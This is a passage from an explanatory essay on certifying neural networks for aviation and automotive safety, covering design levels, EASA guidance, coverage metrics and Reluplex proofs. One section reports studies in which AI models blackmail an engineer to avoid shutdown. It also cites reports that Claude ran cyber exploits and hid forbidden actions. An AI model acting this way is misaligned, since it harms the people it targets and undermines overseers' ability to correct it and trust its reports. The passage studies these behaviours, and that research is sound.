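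In other respects the figure makes machine learning look more compatible with the standard than it is. Many of the techniques that still worked were highly recommended, but mostly for the lower classes of risk, where the standard requires least. The count also leaves out the 41 architectural techniques, which depend on there being an architecture and so might not apply to an end-to-end network. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) went through the requirements of Part 6 one by one, adapted them to networks that learn from labelled examples, and proposed new ones for the gaps. It still described knowledge of how to use machine learning safely as in its infancy.

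### Can training data serve as the requirement?

The missing documents may exist in another form. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) looks for ways to apply existing software safety methods to self-driving cars. In slides on the same work, Koopman and Wagner list what breaks when engineers try to fit full autonomy to the V. The first item is that the requirements and high-level design are "implicit in training data".

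This is partly right for requirements. The labelled photographs do determine much of what a pedestrian detector will count as a pedestrian. As a specification, however, a set of examples permits far too much. Suppose the examples for a network with one input are 0 → 0, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2. The obvious rule is f(x) = x, but every function of the form

f(x) = x + c × sin(πx)

also fits, whatever the value of c, because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. At x = ½ the output is ½ + c, which could be anything. If D is the set of all behaviours that agree with the examples, successful training gives C ⊆ D, at least approximately. The other half of the refinement argument, D ⊆ R, fails because D also contains behaviours that match every example and do something dangerous in between.

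More examples narrow the gaps without closing them. The ACAS Xu table is an unusually thorough training set, but real encounters still fall between its grid points. For these encounters, the table-based version has a written rule to use the nearest point. The network also returns five scores for each one, but no document gives the rule that produces them.

A high-level design, even an implicit one, is harder to find in the data. Examples pair inputs with outputs and leave out the steps between. The ACAS Xu scores are compatible with both a table with a short lookup routine and six layers of 45 nodes, so they don't determine which parts a program should have. When Koopman and Wagner call the design "implicit", they are describing a problem, since a reviewer can't compare anything with a design that nobody has stated.

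Salay and colleagues nevertheless raise a serious objection to requiring a full specification, based on earlier work by Spanfelner and others on driver assistance. Some tasks may be impossible to specify completely. People recognise pedestrians easily but can't write rules that cover every pedestrian and exclude everything else, and there is evidence that human categories of this kind depend partly on examples. If so, a programmer would face the same difficulty, and the problem begins with the specification at the top of the V, before any of the design levels.

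Salay and colleagues recommend that a standard can require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely. For other functions, it should allow machine learning and call for partial specifications, such as the rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. By that criterion, ACAS Xu should keep its table, because its designers could state the right advisory for every grid point and used networks only to save memory. The case for machine learning is stronger for a pedestrian detector, which engineers can't specify completely. But an incomplete requirement doesn't explain why the inner parts have no written tasks. A team could divide the detector into a part that finds moving objects and a part that classifies them, and specify what passes between the two, without defining a pedestrian.

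### A circuit that works without a design

An experiment with electronic hardware shows that a system can perform its task well without even an unwritten design inside it, at least in the sense of separate parts with separate jobs. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a form of artificial evolution to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

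Thompson used a corner of 100 cells on a chip whose small cells a computer can reconfigure. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or outside components for measuring time. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly.

The search started with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the better-scoring strings, with an average of two or three random changes in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. After about 4,100 generations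 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the whole run of 5,000 took two to three weeks. Like gradient descent, this procedure makes many small changes guided by an overall score, but it finds them by chance instead of calculating slopes.

Thompson's program tested which cells mattered by forcing them to a constant value, one after another, and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse. Holding one cell constant severely damaged performance even though its output went nowhere. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, effects that even an accurate wiring diagram would not have shown.

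Thompson argues that human designers have to divide a design into parts because they can't keep track of every physical interaction in a chip. Evolution worked without any understanding of the circuit. It selected only for overall behaviour, and nothing in the way the bits encoded a circuit favoured separate modules.

Thompson therefore had to discover the circuit's limits. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but its output sometimes flickered at 43°C and at 23.5°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. With a conventional circuit, an engineer would choose the operating temperatures in advance and design each part to tolerate them.

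A neural network has nothing like this circuit's unconnected cells, because its nodes can affect one another only through connections in the network architecture. An engineer who has the weights therefore knows every route by which one part influences another. The experiment shows that search can produce a working system without modules, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Other kinds of search may favour modules, and some training methods are designed to assign tasks to particular parts. Still, good performance alone is not evidence that such parts exist.

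### Constitutions as requirements documents

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are a harder case than ACAS Xu or a pedestrian detector because people use them for almost anything. Developers first train them on a huge body of text, then train them further to behave in particular ways. Some developers describe the behaviour they want in long documents called constitutions or model specifications. Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. Such a document belongs at the top of the V-model. It covers conduct and character as seen from outside, and doesn't divide the network into parts or give any part a task.

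Developers can train the network on these documents, which they can't do with ordinary requirements. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this training, mostly on older Claude models, by measuring how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail.

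They first tried the obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%.

Another set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the test. In the last step of producing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about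 blackmail. Anthropic describes a related result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalised from later training.

So a requirements document can shape a network's behaviour in situations it doesn't mention, but this isn't refinement. In the V-model, engineers compare the product with the requirements. Here the requirements are also part of the material used to train the network, and nobody can trace a sentence in the constitution to the weights that implement it. Kutasov and colleagues can show that leaving out a step changes the result on a test, which is evidence that the step influences behaviour, but they can't fully explain why some of their methods work.

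Training on cases close to the test generalised much less well. It reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas but not in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing many of them. A programmer can make the same mistake by adding a special case to the code to make a failing test pass. A reviewer with a unit design would notice that the special case isn't part of it, but someone reviewing a retrained network has no such design and can see only that the weights have changed.

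Claude Opus 4.5 did better, scoring 0% on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues state that this score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found that some kinds of training generalise and others don't. Developers still have to test the finished model to find out which kinds do.

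Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, but they have no design to compare its internal steps with. Lindsey's team, which studies the computations inside models, used to aim mainly to break networks down fully into understandable components and describe how those components interact. The result would have been much like an architecture document written after the fact. Over the past year, the team has prioritized work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

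## What do aviation and automotive standards require in place of the missing levels?

Engineers who want to put a neural network on an aircraft can try to fit it into the existing rules or wait for new ones. The one obvious way to fit the existing rules is to use the network at Level D, where a malfunction would have only minor effects and DO-178C requires almost no evidence about the design levels.

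### Certifying a network under the existing rules

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed the Level D objectives for a network that is trained in advance and doesn't change in flight. In their scheme, engineers train the network during system design, before the software project starts, and programmers then treat the finished network as their low-level requirements. The scheme borrows from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for teams that design software as executable models. It makes some sense because a programmer can write code directly from a formula and a list of weights.

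The weights serve the other purposes of low-level requirements poorly. Nobody can link particular weights to particular functions, so traceability fails. Reviewers can't judge whether the weights are accurate by reading them, and testers can't show that their tests cover the requirements the weights are supposed to express. Structural coverage is also uninformative, because a network does the same multiplications for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

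These problems do not prevent certification at Level D, because the unmet objectives apply only from Level C upwards. The requirements above the network are ordinary text, which engineers can review and test in the usual way. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer could meet every applicable objective with standard methods, and acknowledged that they had not solved the traceability and coverage problems.

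The verification that DO-178C requires depends on how the weights are classified. If a developer stores them in a data file that the program loads, the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they avoid the data file and treat the weights as requirements. Calling the weights requirements does not change their values or add to what anyone knows about them.

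Low-level requirements become mandatory at Level C. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, tried to reach that level with a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Showing the signs to a pilot who stays in charge is a Level D function. Warning the crew or braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission is a Level C function. Fully autonomous taxiing would be Level A or B, which they left for future work.

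The system uses two neural networks, one with a 19-layer core and the other with a 50-layer core, and a monitor. Different people built the networks in different programming languages, with training images from different flight simulators. The monitor, an ordinary program, passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same sign and draw similar boxes around it. Similarity is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It averaged 0.66 on the test images, and the threshold is 0.32, chosen so that the system would answer more than 95% of the time.

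They argue that each network then needs to meet only Level D, although the whole system is at Level C. Of the 23 additional objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final object code. They justified the other 5 by citing the two networks and the monitor. These 5 include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, covering the low-level requirements with tests, and structural coverage, which together make up much of a design level's purpose.

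The argument relies on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. This needs evidence, given how often Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the boxes agree, not how often both networks misread the same sign. Both training sets also follow the same written data requirements, which list morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night, so two teams could follow them and each train a network without any images of signs at night.

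### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. It worked with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, on a W-shaped development process for machine learning. The outer strokes of the W are those of the ordinary V. Between them, the line dips for training, rises to a check of the trained network, and dips again for the code that will run on the aircraft.

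The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, describes the steps in detail. The runway-sign system can illustrate them, although its makers used their own workflow.

The developer writes requirements for the component that contains the network and defines the range of conditions in which it must work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the sign reader, this domain consists of three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. The developer also sets requirements for the data, such as their accuracy, origin and labelling. Experts review all these requirements.

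**Data checks.** The developer collects, labels and cleans the examples, then divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any examples with the other two. To check completeness, the developer can divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. The sign reader's conditions give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 cells. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the data requirements it meets, and their published counts by time of day total 552 images, so more than half of the cells must have been empty. EASA accepts that completeness needs expert judgement in each case, and that nobody can list every possible background in a photograph.

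**Training.** Before training, the developer records the choice of network, the loss, how the weights start out and the performance expected. EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on the gap between the error rate on the training examples and the error rate in operation. One of the formulas it gives is:

gap < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. If d is 11,000, about the number of parameters in one small ACAS Xu network, and δ is 5%, a million examples give a limit of 24 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Getting it below 1 point would take about 1.4 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such limits are often too loose without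 an unreasonable amount of data. A developer can get a tighter limit from a large separate test set, but that evidence again comes from black-box testing.

To verify the trained model, the developer measures its performance on the test set and checks it against its requirements. Further tests add sensor noise, bad weather, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs deliberately constructed to cause errors. The developer must also analyse whether small changes in the training data or starting weights change the result. This partly addresses Salay and colleagues' concern about unstable training, though it covers the network's behaviour and not its internal organisation. If the network fails and is retrained, the developer may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

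In the implementation stage, the developer records a description of the finished network, removes the parts used only for training, and converts the rest to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps with less precise arithmetic. From here on, programmers follow the existing rules for airborne software and hardware.

**Verification of the implementation.** The developer runs the test set on the converted network, compares the results with the original's, and repeats the tests for noise and adverse conditions. The developer then tests the network on its intended hardware, with the real sensors attached.

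The last review covers the verification itself. Among other things, the developer must show that the performance tests cover every pair of conditions in the domain, such as fog with dawn. The sign reader has 166 such pairs, and one image covers 15 of them, so this is far easier than filling 1,296 cells. But testing pairs can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine, such as fog, dawn and the greatest distance. EASA presents this review as support for the absence of unintended behaviour, so it is the closest equivalent in the W to structural coverage. However, the developer counts conditions outside the network, so the count would miss an unintended function that responds to something not on the list.

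EASA sets separate explainability objectives for developers and investigators, and treats them as additional support on the same point. Nothing in EASA's W-shaped process requires anyone to state in writing what any individual part of the network should do.

### What the model description contains

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In slides presented in August 2025, the committee said the problem is that the machine develops the low-level design, and people can't trace that design directly to what the system needs to do (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

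The draft treats the networks and the data processing they need as one unit for assurance, the "machine learning constituent". *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an interim version of the workflow, in which engineers design a model to meet the constituent's requirements, then refine it into one or more "ML Model Item Descriptions", which programmers implement on the target hardware.

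To be usable, such a description has to fix the whole calculation: the layers and connections, every weight and bias, the order of operations and the precision of the numbers. For the toy network that returns its input, it would amount to this, where x is the input:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

A programmer can implement that line, and a tester can check the program against it. This is useful because converting a network from one format to another can change its results without anyone noticing. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) covers this step, where the code on the aircraft must compute what the trained model computed.

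The description contains no reason why the weights are right. If training had wrongly produced a plus sign instead of the minus, the description would have a plus sign too, and an implementation that matched it perfectly would return 2 for an input of −2. In the notation of the refinement argument, let M be the behaviour that the model description permits. Comparing the code with the description gives good evidence that C ⊆ M. The argument also requires M ⊆ R, meaning that the described behaviour meets the requirements, and M is as hard to check against R as the finished program was. The description doesn't break this check into small statements the way a conventional design would.

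The network's description does help limit rechecks. EASA lists which objectives a developer must meet again after various changes to an approved network. If only the aircraft's computer changes, most of the work on data and training remains valid, and the developer repeats mainly the implementation steps. If the developer moves to a new version of the training software, nearly all the training objectives apply again. So the description, like a good unit design, lets the developer keep existing evidence when something at a lower level changes, but a developer who retrains the network must produce the evidence again from the start.

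The missing design is a more direct problem for EASA's rules on ready-made networks. The developer must analyse a purchased network for functions the aircraft doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. If the network recognises dogs as well as aircraft, an engineer can ignore the "dog" output, but finding and switching off the weights that recognise dogs would require a description of the network's internal design that the seller probably doesn't have either.

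### Status in late 2026

Neither the standard nor the regulation is finished. The SAE committee's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

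EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and cover AI trustworthiness in general. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025).

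EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to networks that learn by trial and error and to operations where no human is present, although no one has yet settled how to assure the simplest kind of AI at the highest levels of criticality.

Both European efforts go no higher than Level C. The draft standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and a developer can't use it if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B. EASA's 2024 paper also allows up to Level C for learning from labelled examples, but only up to Level D for learning without labels. It also prohibits lowering the assurance level of items within a machine learning component. That seems to rule out the approach Dmitriev and colleagues took a year earlier, when they assigned Level D to each of their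 two networks inside a Level C system.

### Safety arguments for road vehicles

Car makers have had separate guidance since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard. It adds to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog.

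Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages the data throughout its life cycle, tests the component, and monitors its performance once the cars are on the road. The results go into an assurance argument, a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach is closer than ISO 26262's method tables to what Salay and colleagues asked for, because the developer can choose the evidence and has to explain why it is enough.

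Developers using the University of York's 2021 AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) build such an argument in six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, they fill in a template of claims and attach the evidence. For a pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive. The supporting claims would be that the requirements follow from the hazards, that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, that the trained model meets the requirements on data its developers haven't seen, and that it still does so once installed in the car.

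A critic can attack the weakest claim in such an argument, which is harder to do with a set of test reports. For a trained network, that claim will usually be that the model meets its requirements. In conventional software an engineer could divide the claim among the modules, but AMLAS supports it with tests of the whole model, or formal proof where feasible, along with reasons for the choice of model and training method. AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 set no limit like the one at Level C, so whoever accepts the argument must decide how much evidence a dangerous function needs.

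### The Overarching Properties

A more radical idea is to stop prescribing levels at all. The Overarching Properties came out of an effort, supported by the American aviation regulator, to find what the detailed objectives of standards like DO-178C have in common. Holloway has explained them at length. A product is fit for approval if it has three properties:

- Intent: the written account of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
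- Correctness: the product does what the account describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the account doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

A developer may use any process and documents that support these. Lacking low-level requirements doesn't by itself put a neural network at a disadvantage, so this scheme seems at first to suit machine learning best.

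Showing intent is manageable for ACAS Xu and much harder for a pedestrian detector. Showing correctness depends on the same tests as before. The missing levels make innocuity hard to show, because without traceability links a reviewer can't sort the network's weights into those that the intended behaviour needs and those that it doesn't. The developer may show innocuity in some other way, but the Overarching Properties don't supply one.

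### Can evidence about data replace evidence about design?

| Scheme | What it offers for the lost functions | Main evidence | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules (Dmitriev and colleagues) | Nothing, since Level D hardly asks for them | Tests against written requirements | D |
| Two networks and a monitor | Catches some faults while the system runs | Disagreement between the networks | C, by its makers' argument |
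| W-shaped process | A search for unintended behaviour across listed conditions | Reviews of data, tests of the network | C, or D without labels |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | A reference for programmers, and fewer rechecks when hardware changes | Comparison of code with the model description | C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS | Links from hazards to requirements, data and tests | A structured argument | No ceiling of their own |
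| Overarching Properties | A clear statement that unintended function must be harmless | Whatever the developer can justify | No ceiling of their own |

Much of the new evidence in these schemes concerns data and the training process. Critics can object that the evidence should be about the trained network itself. Two networks could learn from the same well-checked examples and match them all, yet one could behave dangerously on inputs that fall between those examples. Every document about the data would be identical for both networks, but design evidence would show the difference because it describes the product.

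In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the regulator EASA (2026) argues that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that the behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. The W also includes a good deal of evidence about the product, since the developer tests the trained network and then tests it again on the aircraft's hardware. And Graydon and Holloway found that nobody has measured how much safety the traditional design documents add, so no measurement supports a demand that networks match them.

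This is a good argument for collecting evidence about data, but it doesn't show that this evidence can replace a design. A well-checked test set gives an engineer reason to believe that the test inputs are typical of real use, which is one of the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. The engineer can then trust the result of black-box testing more, but the rule still requires the same number of failure-free hours.

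A ceiling at Level C fits this reading fairly well. Aviation authorities generally want failures of the severity behind Level C to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with 100 copies running at once, compared with 3 billion hours for a catastrophic failure. EASA explains its exclusion of Levels A and B more modestly, saying that it has little operating experience with its guidance and no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. Until then, the version of the runway-sign reader that would steer an aircraft by itself cannot be approved under EASA's guidance or the draft standard.

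## How much can testing and formal proof establish without design levels?

EASA's guidance and the draft standard both rely heavily on tests of the whole network, and passing every test gives only the 3/n limit on the failure rate. Researchers have sought more evidence from the network itself. Some measure how much of its interior a set of tests exercises, and others prove mathematically that its output is correct for every input in a given range. Both methods can be applied to a network whose parts have no documented purpose.

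### What structural coverage reveals in ordinary code

Statement coverage, the simplest kind of structural coverage, is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run at least once. Suppose a tester runs every requirements-based test on the conventional ACAS Xu software, and 40 lines never run. A test or a requirement may be missing, the lines may be unreachable, or they may be an unintended function, like the workshop routine that silences all advisories. The tester can find out which by reading the lines and comparing them with the design, then add the test, write the requirement or delete the code.

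Coverage is therefore most useful when it falls short of 100%, because the tester can then identify code that doesn't correspond to any tested requirement. Full coverage doesn't show that the outputs are right.

DO-178C asks for a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in the most critical software. Imagine a rule that sounds an alert when an intruder is near or closing fast, and the sensor data are valid. The rule combines three yes-or-no conditions into one decision, so there are eight combinations. MC/DC requires the tester to show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

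| Test | Near | Closing fast | Data valid | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No alert |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Alert |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No alert |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Alert |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether the intruder is near, tests 3 and 4 only in whether it is closing fast, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the data are valid. If the programmer had forgotten the validity check, test 1 would produce an alert and expose the mistake. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a decision of the same form to introduce its version for networks.

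### Why one test can run a network's whole program

The inference code for a simple network is a few nested loops that run the same number of times for every input. The only branch is in the ReLU, which either keeps a sum or replaces it with zero.

The toy network that returns its input shows how little coverage means here. With an input of 3, the sums in the two hidden nodes are 3 and −3. The program keeps the first and replaces the second with zero, so this one test runs every line and both outcomes of the only choice. The output is 3 − 0 = 3, which is correct. If training had produced a last weight of 1 instead of −1, the network would give the wrong answer for every negative input, but this test would still return 3 + 0 = 3 and pass. Coverage would still be full, because statement coverage only counts lines and the mistake is in a number.

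*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) examined 15 neural networks that did tasks such as steering a car, classifying photographs and detecting malware. In most of them, a single random input ran all the code.

### Coverage measures designed for networks

Pei and colleagues proposed counting nodes instead of lines. They consider a node covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

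neuron coverage = number of covered nodes ÷ total number of nodes

In the toy network, with a threshold of zero, the input 3 covers one of the two hidden nodes. To cover the other, the tester has to try a negative number such as −2, and the faulty network then returns 2. Trying to cover every node therefore exposes the fault here, which statement coverage missed. In each of the 15 larger networks, ten random inputs ran all the code but covered only between 0.3% and 33% of the nodes at a threshold of 0.75.

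Pei and colleagues built a tool, also called DeepXplore, to raise this figure. It uses slopes, as training does, but changes an ordinary input step by step instead of the weights. The changes are meant to make several networks with the same job disagree and to activate nodes that no earlier test has activated. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to work out the right answer by hand. The tool found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network correctly turned left in one picture but steered into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

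Those errors are real, but they don't show that neuron coverage helped to find them. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage aim reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues argue that the tool was finding more varied errors instead of repeating the same one. The altered images did differ more from the originals, but the researchers measured variety by pixel differences, not by counting separate faults. Neuron coverage also reaches its maximum quickly. Starting from 6 to 35 inputs, the tool took at most a little over three minutes to cover every node, excluding certain layers whose nodes were hard to activate.

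Sun and colleagues agreed that full neuron coverage was too easy to reach, and adapted MC/DC to get something stricter. They treat a node as a decision and the nodes in the layer before it as its conditions. Two test inputs cover a pair of nodes in adjacent layers if:

- the sum in the earlier node changes sign between the two inputs
- every other node in that layer keeps its sign
- the sum in the later node changes sign

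Each prototype ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden nodes (50 in each of six layers) but 12,500 such pairs between its hidden layers, so this measure is much harder to satisfy. It resembles MC/DC less than it seems to, because a node's value can change a great deal while its sign stays the same, which can't happen with a yes-or-no condition.

Sun and colleagues' worked example has this problem. The later node computes 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three earlier nodes. For the first test input, a = 0.4 and the others are zero, so the sum is 0.8. For the second, the first node is inactive, b has risen from 0 to 2, and the sum is −14. The definition counts these two inputs as covering the pair formed by the first node and the later one, because only the first of the three earlier nodes changed sign. But the change in b caused the later node's sign change, since the sum would still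 have been −13.2 if a had stayed at 0.4. Sun and colleagues recognise that signs don't capture everything and add three measures that also track changes in value.

### Do these measures track faults?

A coverage measure is useful for guiding tests if raising it tends to uncover more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this by taking existing methods of searching for inputs that a network gets wrong and adding a bonus for activating more nodes. With the bonus, the tests detected fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' wrong answers fell within a narrower set of outputs.

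Other results support the same conclusion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes how Yan and others retrained networks on test cases from a coverage-guided tool. Coverage rose but the networks' quality didn't, and a plain gradient-based search worked better than the coverage-guided one. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Inputs constructed to fool a network exist almost everywhere, so a tool that searches for them will find some whichever nodes it counts, and this makes coverage look effective. Researchers still propose and dispute refined measures, most recently in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a measure that treats each layer separately.

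A future coverage measure might correlate better with faults, but it would still lack the main use of coverage in ordinary code. There, a tester can read a line that never ran and look for the requirement behind it. A node that never activates has no requirement behind it, because nobody assigned it a function. The tester can't tell whether it performs an unintended function, responds to a rare but legitimate situation, or is left over from training and does nothing.

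### How Reluplex proves a property

Engineers can formally prove a property of a network without knowing what its nodes are for. In the notation of the refinement argument, the aim is to show C ⊆ R directly, without a design D between them. Reluplex, a program written by Katz and colleagues, does this by searching for a counterexample. The engineer supplies a range of inputs and the opposite of the desired output. The program then looks for values of all the nodes that fit these constraints and the network's arithmetic. If it finds some, they include an input that violates the property. If it shows that none exist, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between test points.

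The multiplications and additions are easy to handle, because the simplex method, a standard procedure from the 1940s, can decide whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The ReLU is not linear, but each of its two cases is. If s is the sum in a node and t is its output, then:

- active case: s ≥ 0 and t = s
- inactive case: s ≤ 0 and t = 0

Consider the correct toy network again, and the property that for any input x between −2 and 1, the output y is never greater than 1. The sums in the hidden nodes are x and −x, their outputs are t₁ and t₂, and y = t₁ − t₂. A counterexample would need y > 1. There are four combinations of cases to check:

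- First node active, second inactive: x ≥ 0, t₁ = x and t₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- First inactive, second active: x ≤ 0, t₁ = 0 and t₂ = −x, so y = 0 − (−x) = x, which is at most 0.
- Both active: x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0.
- Both inactive: x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, so again x = 0 and y = 0.

None of the four combinations allows y > 1, so the property holds for every number between −2 and 1. In the faulty network, where y = t₁ + t₂, the second combination gives y = −x, so x = −2 produces an output of 2. This counterexample reveals the mistake, which a test with full statement coverage had missed.

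Two nodes give 2² = 4 combinations, but 300 nodes give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Reluplex avoids much of it in practice. In the toy network, once the program assumes that the first node is active, x must be at least 0. Then −x can't be positive, so the program doesn't have to check the case of an active second node separately. In the ACAS Xu networks, settling about 10% of the nodes this way often settled the rest.

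Reluplex also puts off splitting into cases. Katz and colleagues show this by asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The program starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To make the addition right, it raises the first hidden node's output to 0.5, then that node's sum, then the input. All the values are now consistent, so it has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. It considers a node's two cases separately only after five attempts to repair the node.

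### What Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on the 45 prototype networks, though most applied to only some of the networks. The lowest score in these networks is the best. The times are totals for all the networks that gave a result.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held in 41, unfinished in 4 | 110 |
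| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held in all | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 |
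| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Faraway intruder, another region: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 6 |

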